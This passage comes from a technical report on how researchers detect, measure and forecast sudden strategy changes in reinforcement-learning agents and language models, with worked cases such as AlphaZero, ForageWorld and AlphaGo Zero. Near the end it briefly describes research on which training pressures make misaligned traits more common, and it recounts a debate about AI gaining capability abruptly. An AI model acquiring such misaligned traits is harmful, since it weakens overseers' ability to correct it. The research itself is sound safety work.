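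In all these experiments, the model answers each question in a single turn. Yue and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that agents acting over several turns might discover more because they can see the results of their actions. The hide-and-seek agents based on GPT-6 Astra act and observe repeatedly, but they learn by adding to written playbooks, so their results can't show what further reinforcement learning would do to the model's weights. A fair test would give the base model and the trained model the same tools and number of turns, then compare them at small and large k.

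The recent mathematical achievements of language models can't settle the question either. A finished model has been through pretraining and usually several further stages, and researchers can't tell from a proof which stage made it possible. To find out, they would need to give checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning the same problem and the same number of attempts.

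## How a change of strategy is detected and measured

Testing an agent before and after training can show that it has changed. To find out when its strategy changed, and how suddenly, researchers need many checkpoints and a measure of the strategy itself. They save checkpoints often, define the behaviour, count how often it occurs in play, test every checkpoint on the same situations, repeat the run with other seeds, identify when the change happened, and then intervene to find its cause. A mistake at any step can hide a real change or make it look as if one happened when it didn't.

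### Saving enough checkpoints

If an agent behaves quite differently at two neighbouring checkpoints, the change may have taken a single update or the whole interval between them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by self-play. They trained its network for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The network adopted a standard first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, a period covered by about ten checkpoints. With one checkpoint every 50,000 steps, the whole change could have fallen between two of them.

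Checkpoints are sometimes better spaced unevenly. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for three million steps to find a hidden platform in a square arena. They examined only eight checkpoints but took four of them from the first 300,000 steps, when behaviour was changing fastest.

Researchers should also record behaviour throughout the run, because it can change before the reward does. In the language-model runs in *What Broke & Why*, the number of turns per episode rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed. The guide recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening once the count passes roughly 1.5 times its usual level, though it calls this a rule of thumb.

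### Defining the behaviour before looking

Someone who searches enough measures will find one that shows a sudden jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises this problem for BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations. If chance produced a jump in only one in 1,000 of them, there would still be 88 jumps. Choosing the measure in advance avoids this problem.

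A useful measure distinguishes a strategy from its simpler alternative. For example, *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) uses the recorded moves of people and language agents to measure whether repeated play leads them from locally attractive moves to globally stronger ones. This is similar to how this report defines strategic behaviour, by comparison with a myopic agent.

Researchers can miscount strategies even when they define them in advance. Liu and Borisyuk sorted each agent's path into one of five types: stuck, circling, testing a corner, indirect navigation and direct navigation. They labelled 100 to 200 examples of each type by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier was about 80% accurate across the five types and over 90% accurate at the broader distinction of whether a path used the arena's layout.

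In an arena whose walls all look alike, an agent can only visit the corners in turn until it finds the platform. The classifier labelled about 25% of these episodes direct navigation, 25% corner testing and 50% circling, depending on how many corners the agent had to try. It gave one strategy three different labels because it classified the agent's path rather than the rule that produced it.

### Counting behaviour in ForageWorld

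ForageWorld is a survival game built on Craftax. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, designed it to study agents as biologists study foraging animals. The agent lives on a 96-by-96 grid but sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to find cows and water, sleep and survive predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has been eating, so it has to leave a patch and come back later. At each step it earns

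reward = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent earns 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5, and 0.3 when one is below. It earns nothing for exploring, returning to a patch or making a tool.

The team trained agents with PPO and a recurrent memory for three billion steps, using five seeds. They then froze the weights and measured behaviour in arenas the agents had not seen.

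| Behaviour | What the team measured | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Distance from the starting point early in an episode, and how evenly the agent covered the arena | Agents stayed near the start at first, then began to travel much further at around 20,000 PPO iterations |
| Revisiting | Distance from the start late in an episode | Longer trips from the same point |
| Tool-making | How many of two tools the agent made | A sharp rise at the same point, with later refinement |
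| Defence | How often a predator was in view | Gradual improvement that began with the shift |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the early behaviour "fishing", because the agents waited in one place for long periods. The later changes were only partly visible in the reward curve. The reward depends only on the four levels, so two agents that stay equally healthy earn the same reward per step, whatever their strategy. In a related test, agents that could see only what was in front of them ended with similar scores to the standard agents but behaved quite differently.

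The team logged behaviour only every 2,048 iterations, or about 134 million steps, so the shift at 20,000 iterations could have taken 100 million steps and still looked abrupt.

Counting returns to a food patch can't show that an agent remembers it, since an agent that wanders at random also returns to places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent's history with each patch predicted which one it chose. They fitted a regression using the situation 50 steps before each meal at a patch. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators.

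This method counts only trips that ended in a meal. An agent wandering at random would also eat more often where there are more cows, so a preference for those places is weak evidence of memory. Running the same regression on an early checkpoint would show how much of the pattern appears without a strategy.

### The same situations for every checkpoint

An agent that travels further meets more predators, so it may flee more often without having learned anything new about fleeing. To separate a change in policy from a change in circumstances, researchers test every checkpoint on the same situations. Liu and Borisyuk used the same 100 starting positions for every checkpoint of every agent, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used one set of Breakout frames.

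*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) used this method to find strategies that could not be seen from the score. Its 100 agents shared one policy and searched for good solutions to a puzzle with 15 yes-or-no choices. At each step, an agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others before making its next attempt. The average payoff rose steadily over 5,700 epochs of training.

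The researchers then gave different checkpoints the same invented situations. They fixed the agent's own payoff at 50, for example, and varied the payoffs of the other three between 0 and 100. The policy had gone through four distinct strategies:

1. At first it ignored the others and guessed at random.
2. At about 1,500 epochs it began to copy whichever solution was most common.
3. At about 2,500 epochs it switched to copying the best solution.
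4. After 3,000 epochs it began to copy the best solution only if that beat its own, and otherwise searched at random.

Random search seldom helps the agent that does it, but it gives the group new solutions to copy, which can benefit that agent later. The last change of strategy was a return to random search, and the entropy of the policy's output was a clue to it. The entropy fell as the policy assigned more probability to copying, then rose with this return.

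An early checkpoint may never reach the fixed test situations in play, and a tactic that those situations do not call for will not appear in the tests. Researchers therefore need evidence from both fixed tests and the agent's own games.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

Probes apply the same idea to a network's internal activity. AlphaZero's network receives a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. During play, a search program uses both outputs to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues studied the network's 20 main layers, each producing 16,384 numbers for a position.

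They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety. The team wrote another 116, including one for whether a player has both bishops.

1. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the concept's value c for each.
2. They ran the positions through one checkpoint and recorded the numbers z in one layer.
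3. They fitted a linear probe, g = w·z + b, to predict c from z, with a penalty that made the probe use few of the numbers.
4. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.
5. They repeated this for every layer, checkpoint and concept.

The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The researchers fitted other probes directly to the board, to see what the network had added, and to random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit just anything. Because the positions and the fitting procedure never changed, a higher score at a later checkpoint had to come from the network.

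Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored poorly until about 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Scores for many other concepts began to rise around 32,000 steps.

A network may hold information that has little effect on its estimate of a game's result, so the team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate from a handful of concepts. Material, the value of the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important from 32,000 steps. Opening preferences formed between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, when the probability the network gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80%.

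Before seeing these results, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik studied 100 random games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. He found that the network at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 mainly because it misjudged material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main difference was in king safety. His findings agree with the probes, which is good evidence for the order because neither method depended on the other.

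A high probe score does not show that the network uses a concept. The probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, and testing it on held-out positions from the same kind of games would not reveal the mistake. A low score does not prove that the concept is absent either, because the information may be spread over more numbers than the probe is allowed to use. No particular value of r² marks when a network acquires a concept.

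Probes can also detect information that is in the network only because an extra training task put it there. In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the network to output the agent's current position as an extra task. Probes could then predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a simple baseline. Without the extra task, they did no better than the baseline, so the reward alone had not produced this ability.

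### Ratings between checkpoints

In two-player games, researchers often measure progress by letting checkpoints play each other and calculating Elo ratings. The system, which comes from chess, converts a rating difference D into an expected score E, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

To find the difference from a set of results, the formula runs the other way:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

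McGrath and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each row below. Half the rows use openings that lead to sharp tactical fights, and half use quieter, positional ones. The results are for the later checkpoint.

| Checkpoints | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 89.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 87.7% | 341 |
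| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 70.6% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 67.0% | 123 |

The gaps here follow from the formula. The paper gives 343 for the second row and the same figures for the others.

Kramnik had suggested that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues treat these gaps as circumstantial evidence for that, but the evidence is weak. If tactics came first, positional play should catch up later, but the tactical gap is larger in both periods. Quiet openings also produce more draws, which pull the score towards 50% and shrink the gap. And if the games were independent, the difference between the first two gaps would have a standard error of about 18 points, nearly as large as the difference itself.

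A rating also does not show how the stronger side wins. AlphaZero's rating could have risen smoothly while it went from improving mainly at counting material to improving mainly at judging attacks. Its preferences can even reverse while it steadily improves. At one point the network quickly learned to push its queen's pawn on the second move of a common opening, then switched almost as quickly to a knight move.

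Elo ratings measure strength on a single scale. If checkpoint B is rated 200 points above A, and C is 200 above B, then C is expected to score 91% against A. In a game where strategies can beat each other in a cycle, C might lose to A, so each checkpoint should also play much older ones.

### How averaging hides a jump

Suppose 20 runs each jump from a score of 0% to 100% in a single update, at times spread evenly between updates 1,000 and 3,000. Their average score rises in a nearly straight line over that period and is about 50% halfway through, even though no run ever scores between 0% and 100%.

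Averages can mislead about preferences in the same way. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four seeds and compared the final networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two networks assigned about 90% probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence, and the other two assigned nearly as much to a pawn move. The averages across the four are 49% and 45%, although no single network was close to evenly split.

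A falling average can be just as misleading. In one of Liu and Borisyuk's arenas, average performance declined late in training. The counts of behaviour showed that some agents had become completely stuck, rather than all of them getting slightly worse.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this effect with hundreds of small language models that, at each size, differed only in their random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher with one run at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds. These results concern model size, but the same reasoning applies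 to training time.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Sun and Wang analysed thousands of published models and found no sharp jump with size on any of 12 benchmarks. But if different models jump at different sizes, the overall trend will be smooth even if every jump is real.

The remedy is to plot every run and report separately when each run changed and how long its change took. Researchers who line the runs up at their steepest points and average them again need to compare the result with runs in which nothing changed, because lining up random noise in this way also produces a step.

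### How scoring creates a jump

All-or-nothing scoring causes the opposite error. The table applies the earlier formula for a chain of choices, q^H, to a 50-step task.

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |

A 10% increase in the reliability of each step has raised the success rate on the whole task more than 100-fold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. In 100 attempts, an agent at the first level has a 60% chance of failing every time, so it would probably score zero.

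Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden abilities reported in language models arise in this way. Their evidence concerns larger models, not longer training, but the same math applies. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, they found that even the small models succeeded occasionally. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. The researchers also created jumps in image-recognition networks by counting a result only if the network classified several images correctly in a row. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

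Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor test of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the smooth curves are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest.

Other studies found jumps even with continuous measures, which can change by any amount. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed language models through training and plotted their exam results against their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Results improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of runs also remained visible under a continuous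 measure.

In a further reply, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts the arithmetic but disputes the conclusion, arguing that people probably care most about exact success. A program that is 99% correct may not run, and a solution with 49 of 50 steps right may be useless to the user. If so, a jump in whole-task success is a real change in what the model can be used for, even if its underlying skill improved smoothly.

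Both measures are needed because success on each step shows whether the agent itself changed suddenly, while success on the whole task shows when it became useful. In ForageWorld, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the sudden increase in distance travelled, because distance can take any value.

The dispute mostly leaves out how an all-or-nothing reward in reinforcement learning can help cause a real jump, because learning speeds up as successes become more common. Rescoring the results with partial credit after training will not make such a jump disappear.

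### Locating the change

To call a change sudden, researchers need a rule for comparing it with the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score from BIG-Bench. For a measure that rises overall, it is

score = (highest value − lowest value) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring points)

Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that reach 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median change from one model to the next is 10 points. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 8.5. They think Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off score of 100 was too strict.

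The score also depends on the number of checkpoints. A straight line measured at 101 checkpoints has a score of 100, because the total rise is 100 times the change between neighbours. If checkpoints are saved often, steady progress would therefore look like a jump. It is safer to compare the length of the change with the length of the plateaus around it, in the same units of training.

The share of a training run that a change of strategy takes up depends on when training stops. AlphaZero's opening preferences formed over about 35,000 steps, which is 3.5% of the million-step run. McGrath and colleagues call that length arbitrary, and if they had stopped at 100,000 steps, the same change would have taken up 35% of the run.

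The next step is to check whether the training schedule changed at that point. AlphaZero's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell to a tenth of its value at 100,000 steps. The openings changed well before that, so the cut can't explain them. However, several probe scores levelled off at about 128,000 steps, and smaller updates may be part of the reason. McGrath and colleagues also warn that the openings would have changed at a different time if the program had replaced its self-play opponents more or less often.

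Evidence for a change of strategy is more convincing if several measures shift together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about simultaneous breaks in word length, vocabulary and other continuous measures of a model's text. But related measures are not independent evidence. A ForageWorld agent that starts to travel will probably find more materials and meet more predators, so one new habit could change several measures at once.

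### Intervening

Checkpoints can show what changed and when, but finding the cause requires an experiment. Some experiments alter the game, as in the tests with mirrored walls and missing enemies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead altered the agents and their abilities. Agents without a recurrent memory got trapped in small loops and died much sooner, so the standard strategy depends on memory. Agents that could not injure predators moved in much the same way and survived about as long, so the agents' defence must consist mainly of avoiding predators. Measuring how often a predator was in view could not have established this.

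Those experiments show what the finished strategy depends on, but they do not explain the shift at 20,000 iterations. Researchers could test a possible cause by restarting training from a checkpoint saved just before the shift, using several seeds with the suspected factor and several without it. If the shift comes at the same time in both sets of runs, that factor did not trigger it.

Editing a concept inside a network is harder. McGrath and colleagues point out that when a chess queen cannot move because it shields its king, no one can change the position to make the queen safe from capture without changing other facts, such as whether the king is in check. Altering the network's activity avoids this problem but may produce a pattern that never occurs in play, and the network's output may then make no sense. The Sokoban agent, however, usually still solved its puzzles after such edits.

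### What a report of a strategy shift should state

- The definition of the behaviour, and whether the researchers fixed it before looking at the results.
- The interval between checkpoints, in agent steps.
- How often the behaviour occurred at each checkpoint, both in the agent's own play and in a fixed set of situations.
- The number of seeds, with a separate curve for each and a count of the runs that never changed.
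- When the change began and ended in each run, and how long the plateaus on either side lasted.
- Results under both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring, with the number of test attempts.
- Any change to the reward, discount factor, learning rate, opponents or episode length near the shift.
- The intervention that tested the proposed cause, or a statement that nobody has tried one.

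## What the jumps say about forecasting AI capability

Checkpoints show when an agent changed its strategy, but only after it has happened, and a forecaster needs to know beforehand. Researchers can often predict an agent's average performance. They have had much less success predicting which behaviour it will learn next, and even less predicting when that behaviour will appear.

### Fitted curves for average performance

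A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates performance to network size, the amount of data or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Language models suit this method because their prediction error falls smoothly during pretraining, but game scores are less regular. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that averaging 5 or 10 points requires some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 requires little more. The score can therefore rise sharply while the agent's skill improves only slightly.

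Their solution was to measure performance in compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the smallest amount of compute with which a network of any size, trained in the same way, reaches the same return. They fitted the formula

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights, E is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With unlimited practice the second term disappears, and the size of the network sets a ceiling. The formula fitted three games with randomly generated levels, one-against-one Dota 2 and a task of labelling handwritten digits, but only after the researchers left out the start of training. In the games, they had to drop the first 1/64 of each run.

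Intrinsic performance can be converted back into a score only if someone has already trained an agent that reached that score. Hilton and colleagues could therefore extrapolate to larger networks or longer runs, but not to a level of play that nobody had seen. They avoided this problem in CoinRun, where the ratio of failures to successes changes regularly with intrinsic performance (I). In easy mode the ratio was proportional to I^(−0.40), so multiplying intrinsic performance by ten divides the ratio by about 2.5. An agent that fails once for every ten successes would then fail once for every 25.

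Two-player games come with a more regular measure, the Elo rating. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, the rating followed

Elo ≈ 500 × log₁₀(compute) + constant

Each time the board grew by one row and one column, perfect play needed about seven times as much compute, and the first improvement over random play needed about four times as much. Jones used results from smaller boards to predict performance on larger ones, up to 9 by 9. Hex is therefore a rare case in which a fitted curve can also be used to predict when learning will start. But the boards differ only in size, and forecasters seldom have a series of smaller versions of the task they care about.

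Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, brought Elo ratings to single-player games. They let every trained agent play the same set of levels and counted the higher return on each level as a win. A random policy has a rating of zero. In Craftax, the best rating for a compute budget C was

Elo = 224 × log₁₀(C) − 1,987

so an agent with ten times the compute should do better on about 78% of levels. The researchers criticise earlier work, including that of Hilton and colleagues, for not testing its fitted laws on larger runs. They tested theirs at ten times the compute used for fitting, then used them to choose the settings for a run at 100 times, which scored 54.0% on Craftax. Ratings extrapolated well, but the average return did not.

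For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test answers that are correct, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, a run with four times C_mid makes 80% of the total gain. For a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of a 100,000-hour run and correctly predicted the rest. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, a much shorter extrapolation than in Craftax. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

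They also found that methods differed in the highest performance they could reach, and that a method could be ahead early in training but end up behind others. Their curve is a forecast for one training recipe, so a developer who changes the recipe halfway through training needs a new curve.

All these curves work best once learning is well under way. Both Khatri et al. and Hilton et al. left the earliest part of training out of their fits. Zheng et al. dropped their smallest Craftax budget because the best network size briefly fell as compute grew. They connect this to ray interference, in which learning one skill suppresses another, and argue that not every reinforcement learning environment has a scaling law. The curves are least useful during a long plateau before the first success, when forecasters most need help.

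### Predicting how much practice a longer horizon takes

Strategic behaviour depends on rewards that arrive late, so it would help to know how training time grows with the delay. Hilton and colleagues studied this in the digit task, where they could set the horizon h by changing the discount factor:

γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

The agent received the reward for each label immediately, but a longer horizon made the algorithm spread the credit over more earlier actions, which added noise. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is a constant plus a multiple of the horizon length, so doubling a long horizon should roughly double the steps needed. The results matched this prediction fairly well, except at short horizons.

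That is a mild penalty, and if it were the only one, far-sighted tactics would be quite easy to forecast. But the linear rule covers only the extra training needed to work out which action deserves the credit. The digit task has no exploration problem, because one label has no effect on the next digit. An agent that must make ten right choices before it earns anything needs far more extra training, because it rarely succeeds. Most of the long plateaus in games are not caused by the difficulty of assigning credit.

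### What a rating does not forecast

In CoinRun, a good forecast of average performance may reveal little about behaviour. The ratio of failures to successes falls along a predictable line, but that line fits equally well whether the agent has learned to pursue the coin or only to run right, the mistake that Langosco and colleagues studied.

AlphaGo Zero is a more dramatic case. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind trained it from random play, with no human games to copy. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

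After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned which groups of stones can survive, and how to build influence and claim territory. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles across the board at once. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none.

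The program ran about 1,600 search simulations per move in self-play throughout training, so more search cannot explain its change from capturing stones to playing for the whole board. Training had improved the network that guided the search. The program's rating rose smoothly, and someone could have extrapolated it to make a fair guess at the program's strength a day later, but not to predict how it would play for territory or influence.

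Human experience would also have been an imperfect guide to the order in which skills appear. Beginners at Go learn early about ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board where a single distant stone can decide whether the chased stones escape. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought one system could gain capability very fast once it had the right design. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate tools and a great deal of accumulated knowledge, spread across many organisations.

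In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for the first view. It had a simpler design than its predecessors and needed no human games, yet within days it surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries, without slowing down at the human level. Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He argued that one more such tool, for one board game, is weak evidence of how many tools a mind needs to handle everything people do.

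Yudkowsky was right that AI need not stop at the human level. Learning through self-play doesn't limit a program to what people have achieved, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples. Its speed is weaker evidence for his view. The three days of training depended on DeepMind's hardware as well as the learning method, and 4.9 million games is a lot of practice by human standards. People had also spent years on the research behind the network, search and training method. Yudkowsky's larger argument depends on rapid self-improvement, but AlphaGo Zero improved only its play and did not redesign itself.

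Go is also unusually well suited to this method because the rules provide a perfect simulator, every game ends in a clear result, and an equal opponent is always available. Two months later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and shogi with the same algorithm, so the method isn't limited to one narrow game. But all three games have these advantages, and the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform where simulators are poor and success is hard to check.

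Hanson's reply was therefore sound given the evidence of 2017, but it has fared worse as a prediction of how AI would develop. Language models use one general design to write programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions in many fields, which is the breadth Hanson said AlphaGo Zero lacked. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, they start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Their success therefore doesn't fully support either side of the dispute, but it suggests that a simple design can be very general when it learns from what people already know.

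### The same practice with a deeper network

A forecast based only on training time can miss a behaviour that the network is too small to learn. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach given positions, without any hand-designed reward for how they moved. Most networks in such work have fewer than ten layers, but the team tried many more.

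Performance often jumped at a particular network depth, which varied with the task. A simulated humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal and collapsed, but one with 16 layers walked upright. In a U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled and fell, while one with 256 folded up its body and vaulted over the wall.

The three behaviours at 4, 16 and 256 layers came from separate training runs, so they are not stages of one development like AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. The vault also happened in a different environment from the fall and the walk, and a 16-layer agent on open ground had no wall to vault over. The evidence does support the claim that depth can determine which behaviour an agent ends up with, even when the reward for reaching the goal stays the same.

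Deeper networks also use more compute per training step. To separate the effect of depth from that of training time, researchers could train the 4-layer humanoid with as much compute as the 16-layer one and save several checkpoints of both. If the shallow network eventually walked, the extra depth would have changed when walking appeared. If it kept falling towards the goal, depth would have removed a limit that more training could not. The formula of Hilton and colleagues allows for such a limit on performance, because its first term does not shrink with training, but it has no term for how the humanoid moves.

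A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a flat learning curve whether a jump is coming or the network has reached its limit. If it has reached its limit, training a deeper network can still produce a new behaviour that the forecaster could not have predicted from the curve.

### A success rate that is rising but still tiny

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists capability jumps among the phenomena that still lack a concise, predictive theory. There are, however, several candidate early signs of a jump. The simplest is a success rate that has begun to rise but is still far too low to matter.

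In the formula for learning a single decision, the success probability p grows at a rate of about r p² while it is small, so the sign to look for is an almost straight-line fall in 1/p. The table shows one such run, starting from a success rate of one in 1,000 with r set to 1 per step.

| Training step | Success rate | 1/p | Chance that 100 test attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
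| 500 | 0.2% | 501 | 82% |
| 900 | 1.0% | 104 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 9.6 | Under 0.01% |
| 1,050 | 96.8% | 1.03 | Practically zero |

On a normal learning curve, the first 900 steps look flat. Over the same steps, the curve's reciprocal falls by about one per step, and a line through its first few values reaches zero close to step 1,000. In this idealised case, a forecaster could predict when the jump will happen hundreds of steps in advance.

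This early improvement is hard to measure. By step 200 the success rate has risen only from 0.1% to 0.125%, and distinguishing those rates with reasonable confidence takes about 144,000 attempts at each point. Running that many attempts is impractical in a separate test but more feasible during training. In Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, the model made that many in fewer than 190 steps, well within its long plateau, so a run like that would be a good place to test the method.

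In real agents, luck, interference between skills and loss of plasticity can all shift the timing. The line also can't predict a tactic that has never occurred, such as the Craftax achievements that become reachable only after earlier ones. A rising rate can therefore help estimate the timing of a behaviour that someone has already seen and chosen to count, but it is a poor way to discover which behaviour comes next.

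### Progress inside the network

Some changes begin inside a network before they affect what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes the clearest case. Small networks learning to add numbers on a clock face (so that 9 + 5 = 2) first memorise the training examples. Much later, and quite suddenly, they start to get new examples right. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the finished network uses, then measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. It had been growing steadily throughout the period before the network started to get new examples right.

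That result shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. The researchers could not have used it to forecast the change, because they needed the finished network to know what to measure. Barez and colleagues stress that most of the evidence for early warning has the same weakness. But if researchers already know from one run what the complete mechanism looks like, they could watch for it as another network trains and predict when that network's behaviour will change.

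In a study by van der Wal and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, language models trained with different seeds usually acquired abilities at similar stages of pretraining, though a few runs differed substantially from the rest. A forecaster who had seen only one run would not know whether it was an exception.

Experiments can also give stronger evidence than timing that an internal change affects later performance. In one language model, a pattern of attention to grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the pattern delayed the improvement. An early sign that helps cause an improvement is more useful for forecasting than one that only precedes it, because it is less likely to appear in a run where no improvement follows.

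Complexity estimates based on the local learning coefficient are at an earlier stage. They have shifted at the same time as known changes in language models, and in Elliott and colleagues' experiment they rose when the mouse changed its policy. But these matches were found after the fact, and according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that the estimates can predict a transition before it happens.

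Snell and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey describes, predicted whether an ability would appear in language models trained with up to four times as much compute as the models they fitted their method to. They fine-tuned small models on the task of interest, which makes the ability appear in models otherwise too weak to show it. They then measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated back to no fine-tuning to get an "emergence law". The law concerns larger pretraining runs, so it is not evidence that anyone can predict when a strategy will change during reinforcement learning. A good experiment based on this method would be to give copies of an early checkpoint some direct practice at a tactic and measure how little they need before they use it.

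### Which traits does training select?

Another approach is to forecast the direction of a change rather than wait for a particular mechanism to form. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a formal framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). A trait is a property of a model's behaviour that training can make more or less common. TSD quantifies the pressures acting on a trait during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can identify which ones make it more common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research worked on the paper and report confirming the framework in experiments across several training pipelines and models. Apollo is mainly interested in the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

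A related study from November shows in detail how such accounting can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that changes in a trait obey the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is the average level of the trait and s is the trait score of one answer. The weight ω is the probability of that answer after an update divided by its probability before. The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if training favours answers with the trait. The second term is needed only if the score of the same answer can change, for example when researchers measure the trait from the network's internal activity.

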